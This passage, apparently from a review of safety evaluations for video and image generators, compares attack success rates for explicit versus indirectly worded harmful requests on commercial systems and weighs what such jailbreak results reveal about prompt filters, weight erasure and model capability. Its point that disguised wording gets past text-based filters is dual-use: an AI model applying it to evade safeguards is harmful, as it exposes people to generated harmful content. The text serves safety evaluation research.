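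A provider could also rewrite prompts without telling the user, much as TrajShield does. A harmless clip would then seem to come from a hardened model, even though the model that made it would produce harmful content from the original prompt.

In a small experiment, Sun and colleagues rewrote the text of some requests in explicit and indirect versions and sent both to five commercial systems. On average, 30.7% of the explicit requests succeeded, compared with 50.0% of the indirect ones. Kling's rates were 10.0% and 43.3%, and Veo's were 6.7% and 23.3%.

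If the models had lost the ability to produce the content, the wording should have mattered less. The results therefore suggest that the models rely on safeguards that depend heavily on the text, such as prompt filters. They don't rule out changes to the weights, since erasure methods such as ESD also work better on prompts that name the concept than on prompts that avoid naming it.

A model can also appear safe because it is less capable. All four open models produced less harmful content from disguised requests than from direct ones, although none has a filter. Potter and colleagues think the models failed to depict what the disguised prompts implied. VideoCrafter2, which produced the least harmful content of the four, was also the least accurate in their separate test of whether clips showed what the prompts asked for.

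That test can't measure how much a provider's safeguards reduce quality either. Accuracy was 67.6% for Luma, 63.0% for Pika and 45.9% for Nova Reel. Nova Reel, the safest service, was the least accurate of the three. Safety training might have lowered its accuracy, but it could just as well have been a weaker model to begin with. Only a comparison with the same model before safety training could distinguish between these explanations.

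Results for closed services also date quickly, because a provider can change its filters at any time and outsiders can't repeat a test on the old service. Kling's ASR without an added defence was 51.43% in one paper, 75.5% in another and 99.6% in a third. The teams used different prompts and at least two versions of Kling, so the figures don't show whether the system became safer or less safe.

With open weights, researchers can at least run a model without any filters. Farashah and colleagues found that, before any erasure, the MMA-Diffusion prompts produced nudity in 93.20% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 43.30% on version 3.5. The difference could come from safer training data, or from attack prompts developed for older generators working less well on a model with different text encoders. Testing prompts optimised against version 3.5 itself would help separate the two explanations,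 and this requires the weights.
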